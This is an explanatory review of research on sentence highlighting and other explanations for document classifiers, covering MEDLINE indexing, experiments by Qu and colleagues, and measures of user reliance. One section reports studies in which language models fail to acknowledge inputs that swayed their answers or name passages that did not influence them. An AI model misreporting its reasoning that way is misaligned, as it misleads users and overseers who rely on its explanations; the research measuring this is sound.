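# Why users ignore machine explanations they cannot understand: evidence from document-classification interfaces

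## Checking a machine-assigned category: the background

A document classifier is a program that assigns a text to one or more categories, such as a medical topic or a film genre. Search services use classifiers to sort collections too large to sort by hand, and users can then filter their searches by category. Someone who wants research on deaths from a disease might filter medical articles by the topic "mortality" and find, among the results, an abstract about interviews with suicide survivors. The abstract mentions death, but mortality as a medical topic means the number of people in a population who die of a given cause in a set period. The interviews don't measure this, so the label is wrong, and the reader has to notice the error.

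Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, showed that abstract to participants in a laboratory study at the University of North Carolina. Some participants, using a plain interface that gave no grounds for the label, accepted it simply because the text mentioned death. An obvious remedy is to highlight the sentences that led the classifier to the label. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), also called interpretable machine learning, have built many aids of this kind, but a reader may look at the highlighted sentences, fail to see why they matter, and ignore them.

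### Where people meet machine-assigned categories

Filters in a library catalogue or a web shop used to rest on facts that came with each item, such as author, year and price, which need no explanation. Filters based on machine-assigned topics are harder to understand. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, collected examples that were live in May 2021, including research topics in Microsoft Academic and image tags in Google Images. A search in Microsoft Academic for "document classification interface" brought up the topic "Interface (Java)". A searcher could not tell from the label alone whether some of the articles described interfaces written in the programming language Java, or whether the classifier had erred and the right label was "User Interface".

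The largest example in medicine is MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of journal articles, which people search through PubMed. Each record is labeled with terms from a controlled vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). Human indexers chose those terms for decades, but the library moved to automated indexing in 2022, according to its *Use of MeSH in Indexing*. It made the change because the growth of the literature had made manual indexing unsustainable, according to the US health department's inventory of its AI systems (HHS, *Medical Text Indexer-NeXt Generation (MTIX) MEDLINE Indexing*). MEDLINE added 1.4 million records in 2022.

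The first fully automatic indexer, MTIA, used a dictionary of trigger phrases and hundreds of hand-written rules. One rule, which National Library of Medicine staff (2024) described at a public question session, stopped the word "patients" from triggering the heading for humans in veterinary journals, where the patients are mostly animals. In 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network that has no such hand-written rules. Its developers trained it on millions of records from 2007 to 2022, from which it acquired statistical links between an article's headings and its title, abstract, journal name, publication year and indexing year. It uses these links to output the headings that are likely to fit a new article. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 64 publications, reports that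 most articles now have their headings within one business day. Human curators also check roughly a third of the records.

### Why some labels are wrong

The library scores its indexing programs with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that the program assigned. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) reports F1 scores of 74% for MTIX and 58% for MTIA on a random sample of about 40,000 records, with human indexing as the standard. Missing labels lower F1 as well as wrong ones, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that 26% of MTIX's labels are wrong. Most of the gain over MTIA came from recall, while precision stayed about the same.

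Figurative language shows how the errors arise. According to the NLM Technical Bulletin, MTIX will not file an article under "Elephants" because its abstract contains the phrase "the elephant in the room". But Giustini and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,705 records in which "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name, and MTIX had assigned the heading for the apple tree to 135 of them (8%). A statistical link between a word and a heading holds for most texts but fails for some, and more training data reduces the failures without eliminating them. A stricter cut-off for assigning headings produces fewer wrong labels but more missing ones. The standard for judging errors is also uncertain, because human indexers never agreed perfectly with one another.

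Librarians report the indexing errors they find, and the National Library of Medicine fixes some of them. The conference abstract *Characterizing curation* gives two past examples, "red flags" indexed under "Emblems and Insignia" and "sex assigned at birth" indexed under "Infant". It also notes that a record's headings can change from one day to the next, with little more than a new modification date to indicate the change. Researchers are still studying how often MTIX misses or misstates an article's main concepts. *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (Amar-Zifkin and Landry, 2026) described a test on a large random sample in June 2026, with results to follow.

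The classifiers in the laboratory study were weaker and far simpler than MTIX. Qu and colleagues trained one for each of twelve medical topics and tested them on 200,000 randomly chosen articles. Ten had F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.70, while "complications" and "mortality" scored about 0.30. If we assume the mortality classifier found 80% of the articles that belonged to the topic, an F1 of 0.30 implies a precision of about 18%. Roughly four out of five articles under the "mortality" filter would then not belong there, and few users would guess that from looking at it.

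### The task of checking a label

In a scrutiny task, a person sees a document and its machine-predicted category and must agree or disagree with the prediction. Qu and colleagues asked participants to click "yes" or "no" to indicate whether an article was about a given topic within a medical subject, such as mortality within COVID-19. The subject was always correct, but the topic could be wrong.

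A true positive is a document correctly assigned to the category, so the right answer is "yes". A false positive is a document wrongly assigned to it, like the suicide-survivor abstract under "mortality", so the right answer is "no". Users never see the documents that the classifier wrongly left out, because filtering by "mortality" shows only documents assigned to that category. The agreement rate, which the original studies call the "yes rate", is the share of cases in which people accept the prediction. It measures how often people say "yes", not how often they are right, since a person who always clicks "yes" has an agreement rate of 100% and gets every false positive wrong.

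Studies of this task repeatedly use two aids, confidence values and sentence highlighting. A confidence value is the probability the classifier gives to its own prediction, shown as a percentage. In these experiments a document entered a category only when the value passed 50%, so 55% is borderline, though it may sound moderately confident. Sentence highlighting colours the sentences that most influenced the classifier, with a stronger colour for more influence. Only highlighting gives readers something to check against the text, at least in principle. They can read the most strongly coloured sentence in the abstract and judge whether it concerns death rates.

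Both aids are local explanations, meaning they explain one prediction about one document. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all documents, for example by listing the words that weigh most heavily towards "mortality" wherever they occur. Someone checking a label can learn from a global list that the classifier relies on the word "death", but needs a local explanation to see how that word affected the label for the abstract on the screen.

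Researchers also separate what users do from what they believe. Reliance is whether a person follows the prediction in a given case. Trust is how far the person believes, or says, the system deserves to be followed. Suppose two readers both click "yes" on the suicide-survivor abstract. One thinks the classifier is usually right. The other thinks it is poor, but finds the abstract hard to read and has ten more to get through. They differ in trust but rely on the classifier equally, and since the label is wrong, both are overrelying on it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a study of a chat assistant that explains predictions, likewise treats trust as a measure of perception, separate from measures of behaviour. The usual goal is for users to follow the system when it is likely to be right and override it when it is likely to be wrong, which Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) call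 appropriate reliance in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

### Where the claim about ignored highlights comes from

The claim that readers ignore highlights they cannot understand appears in a later paper by the same researchers, *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024). The paper reviews earlier work in which explanations had puzzled people, and its first example is the researchers' own experiment. They wrote that participants had spoken of "ignoring such explanations when they could not understand why the sentences were important."

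That is one sentence in a literature review, with no count of how many people said so. The 2023 paper contains no equivalent statement. The closest it has is a handful of interview remarks about highlights that made no sense or that accompanied a low confidence value. The researchers ran the interviews themselves and are well placed to summarise them, but a summary written afterwards is weaker evidence than a measured result would be.

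In the same paper, Qu and colleagues use the term "unintuitive feature" for one source of this puzzlement. It means a word or passage that predicts a category in the data, although a person cannot see why. In reviews of car products, for example, "fit" predicts a negative review because buyers mention fit when the part did not fit, while satisfied buyers take it for granted. The researchers distinguish these features from words that predict a category only through some accident of the training data and would fail on new texts. A reader looking at a coloured sentence cannot easily tell which kind it is.

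### Three responses to a puzzling highlight

A classifier might correctly label a review of a car accessory as negative and give the strongest colour to a sentence containing "fit", but the reader cannot see why. At least three things can happen next.

The reader may ignore the highlight and decide as if it were absent. Some readers never look at it. Others look, get nothing from it and set it aside, and the 2024 claim is about them. Readers who ignore the highlight may still accept the prediction, either because they trust the system in general or because they read the whole review and reached the same answer.

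Some readers instead treat the highlight as evidence against the prediction, reasoning that if the classifier relied on that text, the label is probably wrong. Chen and colleagues observed this reasoning when they asked 26 people to think aloud while judging incomes and classifying biographies with machine help. One way participants came to override a prediction was by using their own sense of which features matter to find evidence that discredited it. A participant in the 2023 laboratory study described doing much the same with highlighted sentences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) extends the point to trust, with the example of a user who expects content words to be highlighted, finds the highlight on punctuation and words like "the", and thinks less of the model as a result.

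Rejecting a label because the highlighted text looks irrelevant is often good reasoning. Such a highlight can be the best available sign that the classifier has made a mistake, and exposing mistakes is one reason to show highlights. But this reasoning fails when the classifier relies on unintuitive features. The reader of the car review would reject a correct label and feel they had checked it carefully.

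Finally, the reader may invent a reason, such as that "fit" is coloured because the classifier has picked up sarcasm, or because the reviewer also bought the wrong size. The reader then accepts the label, which happens to be correct, but may apply a false rule to the next review. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, argue that people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions about what is plausible. In their main experiment, 50 crowdworkers saw sentences with randomly coloured words and rated from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been to the model. Irrelevant properties such as word length shifted the ratings, even though the colour showed the importance directly.

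Qu and colleagues cite that experiment as showing that participants made up incorrect reasons for the highlighted words. Importance ratings are rather indirect evidence for this, since a person can misjudge a colour without inventing a reason for it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They report that users invented information that the explanations did not contain and were overconfident when they did so. This happened more with explanations that were easy to understand. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) makes the compatible point that people can correctly read what an explanation displays and still confabulate the rest. A test of whether users understood the highlight as shown could therefore miss the problem.

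An evaluator who looks only at final decisions cannot tell whether people ignored a puzzling explanation, took it as a sign of error, or invented a reason for it. Averages can hide these differences too. Suppose 100 people judge the same article, and 60 accept its label when nothing is highlighted. When a puzzling highlight is added, ten of the 60 take it as a sign of error and switch to "no", while ten of the other 40 invent a reason for it and switch to "yes". The agreement rate is still 60%, the same as if everyone had ignored the highlight. Experiments with deliberately wrong explanations have a similar weakness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that the experiments it reviews measured only the combined accuracy of people and machine, so a drop in accuracy could reflect a change in trust or reliance rather than in understanding.

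The right fix depends on how users responded. If they never looked at the highlights, making them more prominent might be enough. That would do little for users who looked and gave up, because they need to know why the highlighted sentence matters. It could well make things worse for users who reject correct labels because "fit" sounds like praise, or who have already decided that the sentence is sarcastic.

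## How a system picks the sentences to highlight

Qu and colleagues used the same short calculation to colour sentences in both North Carolina studies, for film genres in 2021 and medical topics in 2023. It takes a classifier trained on whole documents, runs it on one sentence at a time, and turns each result into a shade of colour. The method takes little computation and stays fairly close to what the classifier does, but its highlights can look wrong to a reader even when the calculation has worked as intended.

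### From word counts to colours

The classifiers were logistic regressions, which are among the simplest programs that can sort text. They ignored word order and used only how often each word occurred. The researchers left out rare words and very common ones, such as "the". Training gives each remaining word a weight, which is positive if the word raises the probability of the category and negative if it lowers it. To classify a text, the program adds up the weights of its words, plus a fixed number called the intercept. It converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%.

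In the 2021 study, researchers trained one classifier for each of 16 film genres, using 24,346 plot summaries from Wikipedia. In the 2023 study, Qu and colleagues trained each topic's classifier on 150,000 articles that had the topic and 150,000 that did not. In both studies the labels applied to whole documents, and nobody had marked which sentences justified them.

To choose the highlights, the system treats each sentence as if it were a complete document and runs the classifier on it. The result, P_raw(t|s), is the probability that sentence s on its own belongs to topic t. The system then rescales it:

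P_norm(t|s) = max(0, P_raw(t|s) − 0.5) / 0.5

The system gives 0 to every sentence with a raw probability at or below 50% and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. It then sorts the values into five levels. In the 2021 interface, values up to 0.20 counted as "not influential" and values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "less influential", and the other three levels were stronger. A sentence therefore needs a raw probability above 60% to leave the bottom level.

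### An example with invented weights

Suppose a classifier for "hematology", the study of blood, has an intercept of −1.0. It gives "plasma" a weight of +2.2, "platelet" +1.6, "patients" +0.1 and "surgery" −0.9, and every other word 0. An abstract with three short sentences would come out like this:

| Text | Total (z) | Raw probability | Rescaled | Colour level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Patients received plasma." | −1.0 + 2.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 3 of 5 |
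| "Future work should study platelet counts." | −1.0 + 1.6 = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 2 of 5 |
| "Surgery followed within a week." | −1.0 − 0.9 = −1.9 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Whole abstract | −1.0 + 2.2 + 0.1 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 2.0 | 0.88 | | |

The interface would show 88% confidence above an abstract in which no sentence is highlighted more strongly than the middle colour, so a reader could reasonably wonder where the confidence came from.

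The cause is the intercept, which is added once to the abstract's total but also once to each sentence's total. The three sentence totals include three penalties of −1.0 and add up to 0, while the abstract's total includes only one penalty and is 2.0. In general, for n sentences and an intercept b, the document's total is the sum of the sentence totals minus (n − 1)b. A negative intercept makes sense for whole abstracts, since an abstract with no blood-related words probably isn't about hematology. But most sentences lack such words even in a hematology paper, so the same penalty is too harsh for them.

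A negative intercept can remove the colours entirely. With an intercept of −1, if ten sentences each contained words worth +0.3, the document would reach 88%, but each sentence alone would get 33% and no colour. A positive intercept would have the opposite effect and could colour sentences with no relevant words. How much this mattered in the real interfaces depends on the intercepts that training produced.

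Punctuation also affects the highlighting. If "plasma" and "platelet" had been in the same sentence, that sentence would have had a raw probability of at least 94% and received the top colour, but the abstract's score would have stayed the same.

The arithmetic also explains why borderline documents tend to have few highlights, which participants in the 2023 study found unhelpful. With an intercept of −1.0, the words in a document at 55% are worth only 1.2 in total. A single sentence needs words worth about 1.4 to leave the bottom level, which is possible only if words elsewhere in the document lower the total.

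The colours rank the sentences correctly, at least for a classifier that adds up plain word counts. The intercept lowers every sentence's score by the same amount, so no sentence has a stronger colour than the one that contributed most to the document's score.

### Why a highlight can look senseless

In the example, "plasma" accounts for nearly all of its sentence's score. The word alone would give the sentence 0.54, and "patients" raises this only to 0.57. A sentence about plasma televisions would also score 0.54 if its other words carried no weight. Readers who expect a bright sentence to be full of relevant terms may search it for evidence that isn't there.

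Word counts also leave out context. The sentence about platelet counts describes research that nobody has done yet, so it is weak evidence of the article's topic. The classifier gives "platelet" the same +1.6 wherever it appears, even in a sentence reporting that the team "did not measure platelet counts". In the 2023 study, a highlighted sentence contained words relevant to the topic but referred to future research, and the highlight helped to show why the system was wrong. Other participants overlooked the context, as the classifier had, and accepted false labels.

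The calculation also produces only weights, without reasons for them. Readers can work out for themselves why "plasma" matters, but this is harder for unintuitive features such as "fit" in reviews of car parts or "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews.

The highlighting also leaves out evidence against the label. The surgery sentence lowers the abstract's probability from 95% to 88%, but it gets the same score of zero as a sentence with no relevant words. The 2023 instructional video told participants that "unhighlighted sentences contain no evidence". That is wrong for the surgery sentence, which contains evidence against the label, and for the ten weak sentences, which together raised the document's probability to 88%. The omission is a problem for people whose task is to catch false positives, because they need evidence against the label most.

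### Faithful and plausible highlights

All of these highlights may be puzzling, but they come from the classifier's own weights. Researchers call a highlight faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, illustrates the difference with an invented film review. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. A classifier labels the review negative, mainly because "Iran" occurs in many negative reviews in its training data. A highlight on "Iran" would show the real cause but look strange to readers, who would find a highlight on "disappointed" more sensible.

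Jacovi and Goldberg argue that designers shouldn't aim for plausibility at all. Users want to find out how the system reached its decision, and a convincing highlight can persuade them to accept a wrong one. The 2021 study similarly distinguishes justification, which offers a plausible explanation, from transparency, which gives an honest account of how the system works. Its researchers classed their own highlights as transparency.

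*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two common tests of faithfulness that work by removing text. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls without the highlighted text. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted text alone preserves the prediction. The highlights in the invented abstract pass both tests. Removing the two coloured sentences lowers the probability from 88% to 13%. Keeping only those two raises it to 95%, because the surgery sentence is no longer included.

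According to the same work, removal tests can take away useful context or leave a text unlike anything in the training data, so the model's prediction may change as much because of this damage as because of the missing evidence. This matters less for a model that only counts words than for a neural network, which also responds to word order and grammar.

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with passages that people have marked. Evidence suggests that this comparison is a poor substitute for removal tests because plausible highlights are not generally faithful. *ICE* (2026) found no detectable relationship between plausibility and faithfulness in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, although its sample was small. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotations.

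An odd-looking highlight isn't necessarily faithful to the model. In one case in *ICE*, a gradient-based method highlighted "a" in a review that contained "gorgeous". Such methods use gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each word. The choice of "a" also failed the removal tests. A reader who sees "a" highlighted can't tell whether the model relied on that word or the highlighting method made a mistake.

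### What readers may take a highlight to mean

Readers also have to guess how a highlight relates to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg group the likely guesses into two kinds. Readers may take the highlighted text as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision the model made from the full text.

The highlights in the North Carolina studies can be read as evidence for the label, but not as a summary. Any sentence with a rescaled value above zero would get the label if it were the whole document. But the classifier scores the full document, so uncoloured sentences can also affect the score. People who read only the coloured sentences, as some participants in the 2023 study did, may miss text that affected the result.

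In some systems, the highlights serve as a summary by design. One component selects part of the text, and a second predicts the label from that part alone. Researchers have treated such highlights as faithful because the predictor receives no other text. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the selector could learn to encode the label in the position of the highlights or the number of commas in them, in which case the highlighted words would not explain the prediction.

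To test whether a predictor could classify documents from the positions of the highlights alone, researchers trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlighted positions, with the words removed. For one system that sorted film reviews into two classes, this classifier was 69% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't prove that the system's own predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the design prevents it.

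### Highlights from other methods

A logistic regression has a weight for each word that anyone can inspect. Neural networks such as MEDLINE's MTIX have no single weight per word, so their highlights have to be computed another way.

Attention weights require the least extra computation, because many neural networks already calculate them to determine how much each word draws on the others. An interface can colour the words with the highest values. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these weights are faithful, meaning that they show what caused a prediction. *ICE* adds a reason for caution about the tests of faithfulness. It evaluated attention highlights in 28 combinations of model and dataset, altering the text in two different ways. In five of the combinations, whether the highlights counted as faithful depended on the type of alteration.

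LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The highlights show the linear model's weights, so they reflect the original model only as well as the linear model approximates it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that LIME and attention often produce plausible explanations that aren't faithful.

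SHAP measures how much the output changes when a sentence is added to the text, averaged over every order in which the sentences could be added. For the invented abstract, starting from an empty text and working with totals, the plasma sentence gets +2.3, the platelet sentence +1.6 and the surgery sentence −0.9. These add up to 3.0, the distance from the intercept of −1.0 to the final total of 2.0. SHAP therefore counts the intercept only once, and it gives the surgery sentence a negative value that an interface could show in another colour. It still can't explain why "platelet" matters or detect that the sentence is about future work.

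Some recent highlighters mark relevant text without trying to show what influenced the model's output. *Jevidence* (2026) looks for text relevant to a question "regardless of the model's output". *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) adds a component trained on sentences that annotators or another language model had marked as supporting the correct answer. Its evaluation measured agreement with those marks, but not whether removing the sentences changed the model's output. Such highlights could help someone checking a label, who mainly wants to find the relevant passage. But they look the same as highlights that show influence, so an interface has to make clear which kind it displays.

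### Passages named by a language model

A designer can also ask a language model which sentences led to its answer. The model generates this list as it does any other text, and nothing guarantees that the listed sentences affected the answer. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that such lists contain some information about the model but do not reliably show what led to a particular answer.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to sentence highlighting. Models read transcripts of mathematics lessons and rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Nine language models named the ten sentences that had influenced their rating most, while SHAP picked ten for each of eight smaller models trained for the task. The researchers then deleted the sentences one by one and had the same model rate the transcript again.

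Deleting the sentences SHAP picked generally shifted the ratings more consistently than deleting those the language models picked. However, the largest average shift came from a language model, Qwen3 235B, at 0.039 points per deleted sentence, compared with 0.033 for SHAP's best result. On average, SHAP's lists and the language models' lists shared only one or two of their ten sentences. Part of this difference may arise because SHAP was explaining different models, which could have relied on different sentences. But deleting SHAP's top sentence often shifted the language models' ratings too, which suggests that the language models had omitted influential sentences from their own lists.

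These effects are small. Deleting ten sentences moved the rating by less than 0.4 points, and the smaller models were barely more accurate than a constant guess. The averages also combine rises and falls, so the effects of sentences that mattered in opposite directions can cancel out.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports more favourable results for language models. The study, since revised to include Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, prompted four models to mark the words behind their classifications of film reviews and news articles. Masking those words reduced the models' confidence at least as much as masking words that people had marked. Gradient-based methods were worse at finding the few most important words, and often picked formatting markers or source names such as "Reuters".

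The comparison somewhat favours the language models, though. The researchers ranked the words that models and people had marked according to how much masking each word affected the output, and the models' advantage shrank when their words were masked in random order. The researchers also tested only cases that the models had classified correctly, but users checking labels most need help with the wrong ones.

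Other studies tested whether models could identify the influence of larger pieces of information. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B about nine documents for each of 200 controversial questions and asked which one, if removed, would change its answer most. It named the right document for 26% of the questions, compared with roughly 11% for a random guess. The documents shifted this model's answers very little on average, so the most influential one may often have had only slightly more effect than the others.

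In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models questions that came with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its response by naming anything it had relied on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four attempts when it was absent. Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The models' accuracy, averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 50% to 66%, and guessing would give 50%.

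Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on statements that matched the measured influence, which raised the models' accuracy substantially, to between 85% and 90%. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at judging other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages, so a developer would need to train on the kind of text that the interface highlights.

An explanation can help someone predict a model's other answers even if it misses the cause of the answer it explains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models predicted how these 18 would answer slightly altered questions, such as one about a patient of a different age. Seeing the original explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor.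 These were free-text explanations of short profiles, so the figures may not apply to highlighted sentences.

Hong and Roth (2026) tested sentences as explanations in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They altered the input to find its most influential parts, then gave those parts to a language model that had to predict another model's answers. Seeing the most influential sentence improved its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while seeing the most influential word made almost no difference. A rationale that the other model wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. This supports highlighting whole sentences, although it is not yet known whether human readers benefit in the same way.

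Designers who use passages picked by a language model can check a passage by deleting it and seeing whether the model's answer changes, but one run isn't enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that ordinary removal tests are unsuitable for such explanations, partly because a language model may answer differently when given the same text twice. Designers can make the check fairer by comparing several answers with the passage to several without it, and by deleting random passages of similar length to see how much the answer changes when other text is removed.

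## Testing whether highlights improve decisions

A highlight can accurately reflect how the classifier works and still not help someone checking a label. The direct test is to compare how accurately people judge documents with and without highlights. Qu and colleagues ran such a test with film genres in 2021 and another with medical topics in 2023. When people saw both highlights and confidence values, their accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points in the film study and by 3.1 in the medical study. Only the rise in the film study was statistically significant.

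### How the experiments worked

In the film study, 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each judged the predicted genres for 40 plot summaries. Each summary came with two or three genres, and the right answer was "yes" only if all of them were correct. The interface changed after every ten films. One version showed only the plot and the genres, one added confidence values, one added sentence highlighting, and one added both.

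In the medical study, Qu and colleagues recruited 30 people who had, or were working towards, a graduate degree in a STEM field. Eighteen had a background in information and library science and only eight in biomedical science. Each person judged 24 abstracts, 12 with no aids and 12 with both. Each abstract had one predicted topic, and the screen always showed a short definition of it.

Every participant in the study used every interface. People differ a lot in how carefully they read, so if one group had used highlights and another had not, a few careful readers in the first group could have made highlighting look helpful. Comparing each person's results across interfaces removes most of that risk, but if the same interface always came last, practice would improve its results or boredom would worsen them.

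The researchers therefore rotated the order of the interfaces. Four workers judged each batch of 40 films in the same sequence, but each worker started with a different interface. Each set of ten films appeared once under every interface, so an easy set couldn't favour one of them. In the medical study, two people judged each batch of abstracts, one starting with the aids and the other without them.

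Rotation doesn't remove what people carry over from one interface to the next. One film was wrongly labeled "crime", and the strongest highlight fell on a sentence introducing an insurance agent, probably because the classifier associated "agent" with crime. Someone who has seen a mistake like that may stay suspicious after the highlights are gone. This would improve their decisions with the plain interface and make the highlights look less useful than they are.

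In the film study, the researchers also replaced 20 workers who had typically spent 12 seconds or less on a film. People who click at random score about 50% with any interface, so including them shrinks any measured difference between interfaces.

### Why half the labels were wrong

In both studies, exactly half of the labels in each block were wrong, so a participant who always clicked "yes" or always clicked "no" would score 50%. An average clearly above 50% therefore has to come from telling right labels from wrong ones. If 90% of the labels had been right, a participant could have scored 90% by always clicking "yes", and an interface that merely persuaded people to agree more often would have appeared to improve their decisions.

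Participants knew that the system made mistakes, but not how many. In the medical study, Qu and colleagues deliberately withheld the error rate because people using a search service rarely know it. That is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from the agreement rates. Participants in the film study accepted 70% to 74% of the labels, which the researchers called a strong bias towards agreeing.

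Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can show bias only if participants have enough information to work out the best answer. They need to know how their answers will be scored and have some basis for judging how likely each outcome is. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flawed decisions made with AI help, only ten met this standard. The North Carolina participants had no information about the error rate, and they were paid the same amount however they answered. Someone who expects a working recommender to be right four times out of five has a good reason to click "yes" when unsure. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between interfaces, because participants were equally uninformed under all of them.

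The 50% mix made the medical study's confidence values too high, on average, for the articles that participants saw. Every topic label had a confidence above 50%, but only half of the labels were right. The film study may have had less of this problem, since two genres at 70% each have only about a 50% chance of both being right if the errors are independent.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends on both accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones, and an aid can improve one while worsening the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that some kinds of AI help in fact-checking raised people's accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

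Beside accuracy, Qu and colleagues reported the agreement rate in both studies, as well as precision and recall for the labels that participants accepted. They didn't report the share of wrong labels that participants accepted, which is the most direct measure of overreliance, but it follows from the other figures. Because half of the labels were right, the agreement rate is the average of two shares, the right labels accepted (recall) and the wrong labels accepted. So:

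wrong labels accepted = 2 × agreement rate − recall

For films with no aid, that is 2 × 73.3 − 81.0, or about 66%.

| Interface | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Precision | Recall | Wrong labels accepted (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, no aid | 57.7% | 73.3% | 55.9% | 81.0% | 66% |
| Films, confidence values | 57.7% | 74.3% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 67% |
| Films, highlights | 60.4% | 69.7% | 58.1% | 80.0% | 59% |
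| Films, both | 62.2% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 83.1% | 59% |
| Medicine, no aids | 60.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 68.3% | 48% |
| Medicine, both | 63.1% | 58.6% | 63.9% | 71.7% | 46% |

The derived column helps clarify two confusing figures. In the film paper's best case, participants accepted 59% of the wrong labels. The paper concludes that they "still accepted about 40% false positives", but 40% matches the share of accepted labels that were wrong (100% minus the precision of 59.7%). The medical paper gives the agreement rate without aids as 58.3% in its results section and 58.6% in one other place. Its accuracy and recall figures imply 58.3%.

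Another way to separate the two kinds of success comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It describes a set of yes-or-no decisions with two numbers:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In the scrutiny task, H would be the share of right labels accepted and F the share of wrong labels accepted. Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell right labels from wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before accepting a label, and a negative value means they lean towards accepting.

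An explanation can shift people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need to say "yes", while their accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups with and without AI help. But a recommendation from the AI lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this shift.

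Neither set of measures shows whether the system changed anyone's mind. A reader who accepts a wrong label may have followed the system or may have made the same mistake independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. To tell these cases apart, 20 of them had people decide first, then see the AI's advice, after which they could revise their answer. The researchers could then count how often people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

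That procedure suits highlights less well. Highlights can guide people's reading, as some participants in the medical study said in interviews, but this benefit mostly disappears if people read the whole text before seeing the highlights. The North Carolina studies showed the label and the aids from the start, which is closer to how people would use them. These studies can show whether fewer people accept wrong labels when highlights are present, though not why any one person accepted a label.

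### Highlights helped people reject wrong genres

Confidence values alone left accuracy in the film study at 57.7%. Highlights alone raised it to 60.4%, which was not a significant improvement. Both aids together raised it significantly, to 62.2%. Highlights alone also did not raise accuracy in earlier research, including a study of toxic online comments.

However, comparing highlights alone with no aid uses only half of the data, from two of the four interfaces. Across all four, average accuracy was 61.3% for the two with highlights and 57.7% for the two without, a difference of 3.6 points. Each pair covers 4,000 judgements, so the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 1.1 points. A difference more than three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. The same calculation for confidence values gives a difference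 of 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. This rough check treats all judgements as independent, but it suggests that the highlights did help.

Highlights helped mainly by exposing errors. Participants accepted about 66% of the wrong labels with no aid and 59% with highlights, whether or not they also saw confidence values. The sentence about the insurance agent shows how this could work, because a reader can see at once that selling insurance isn't a crime.

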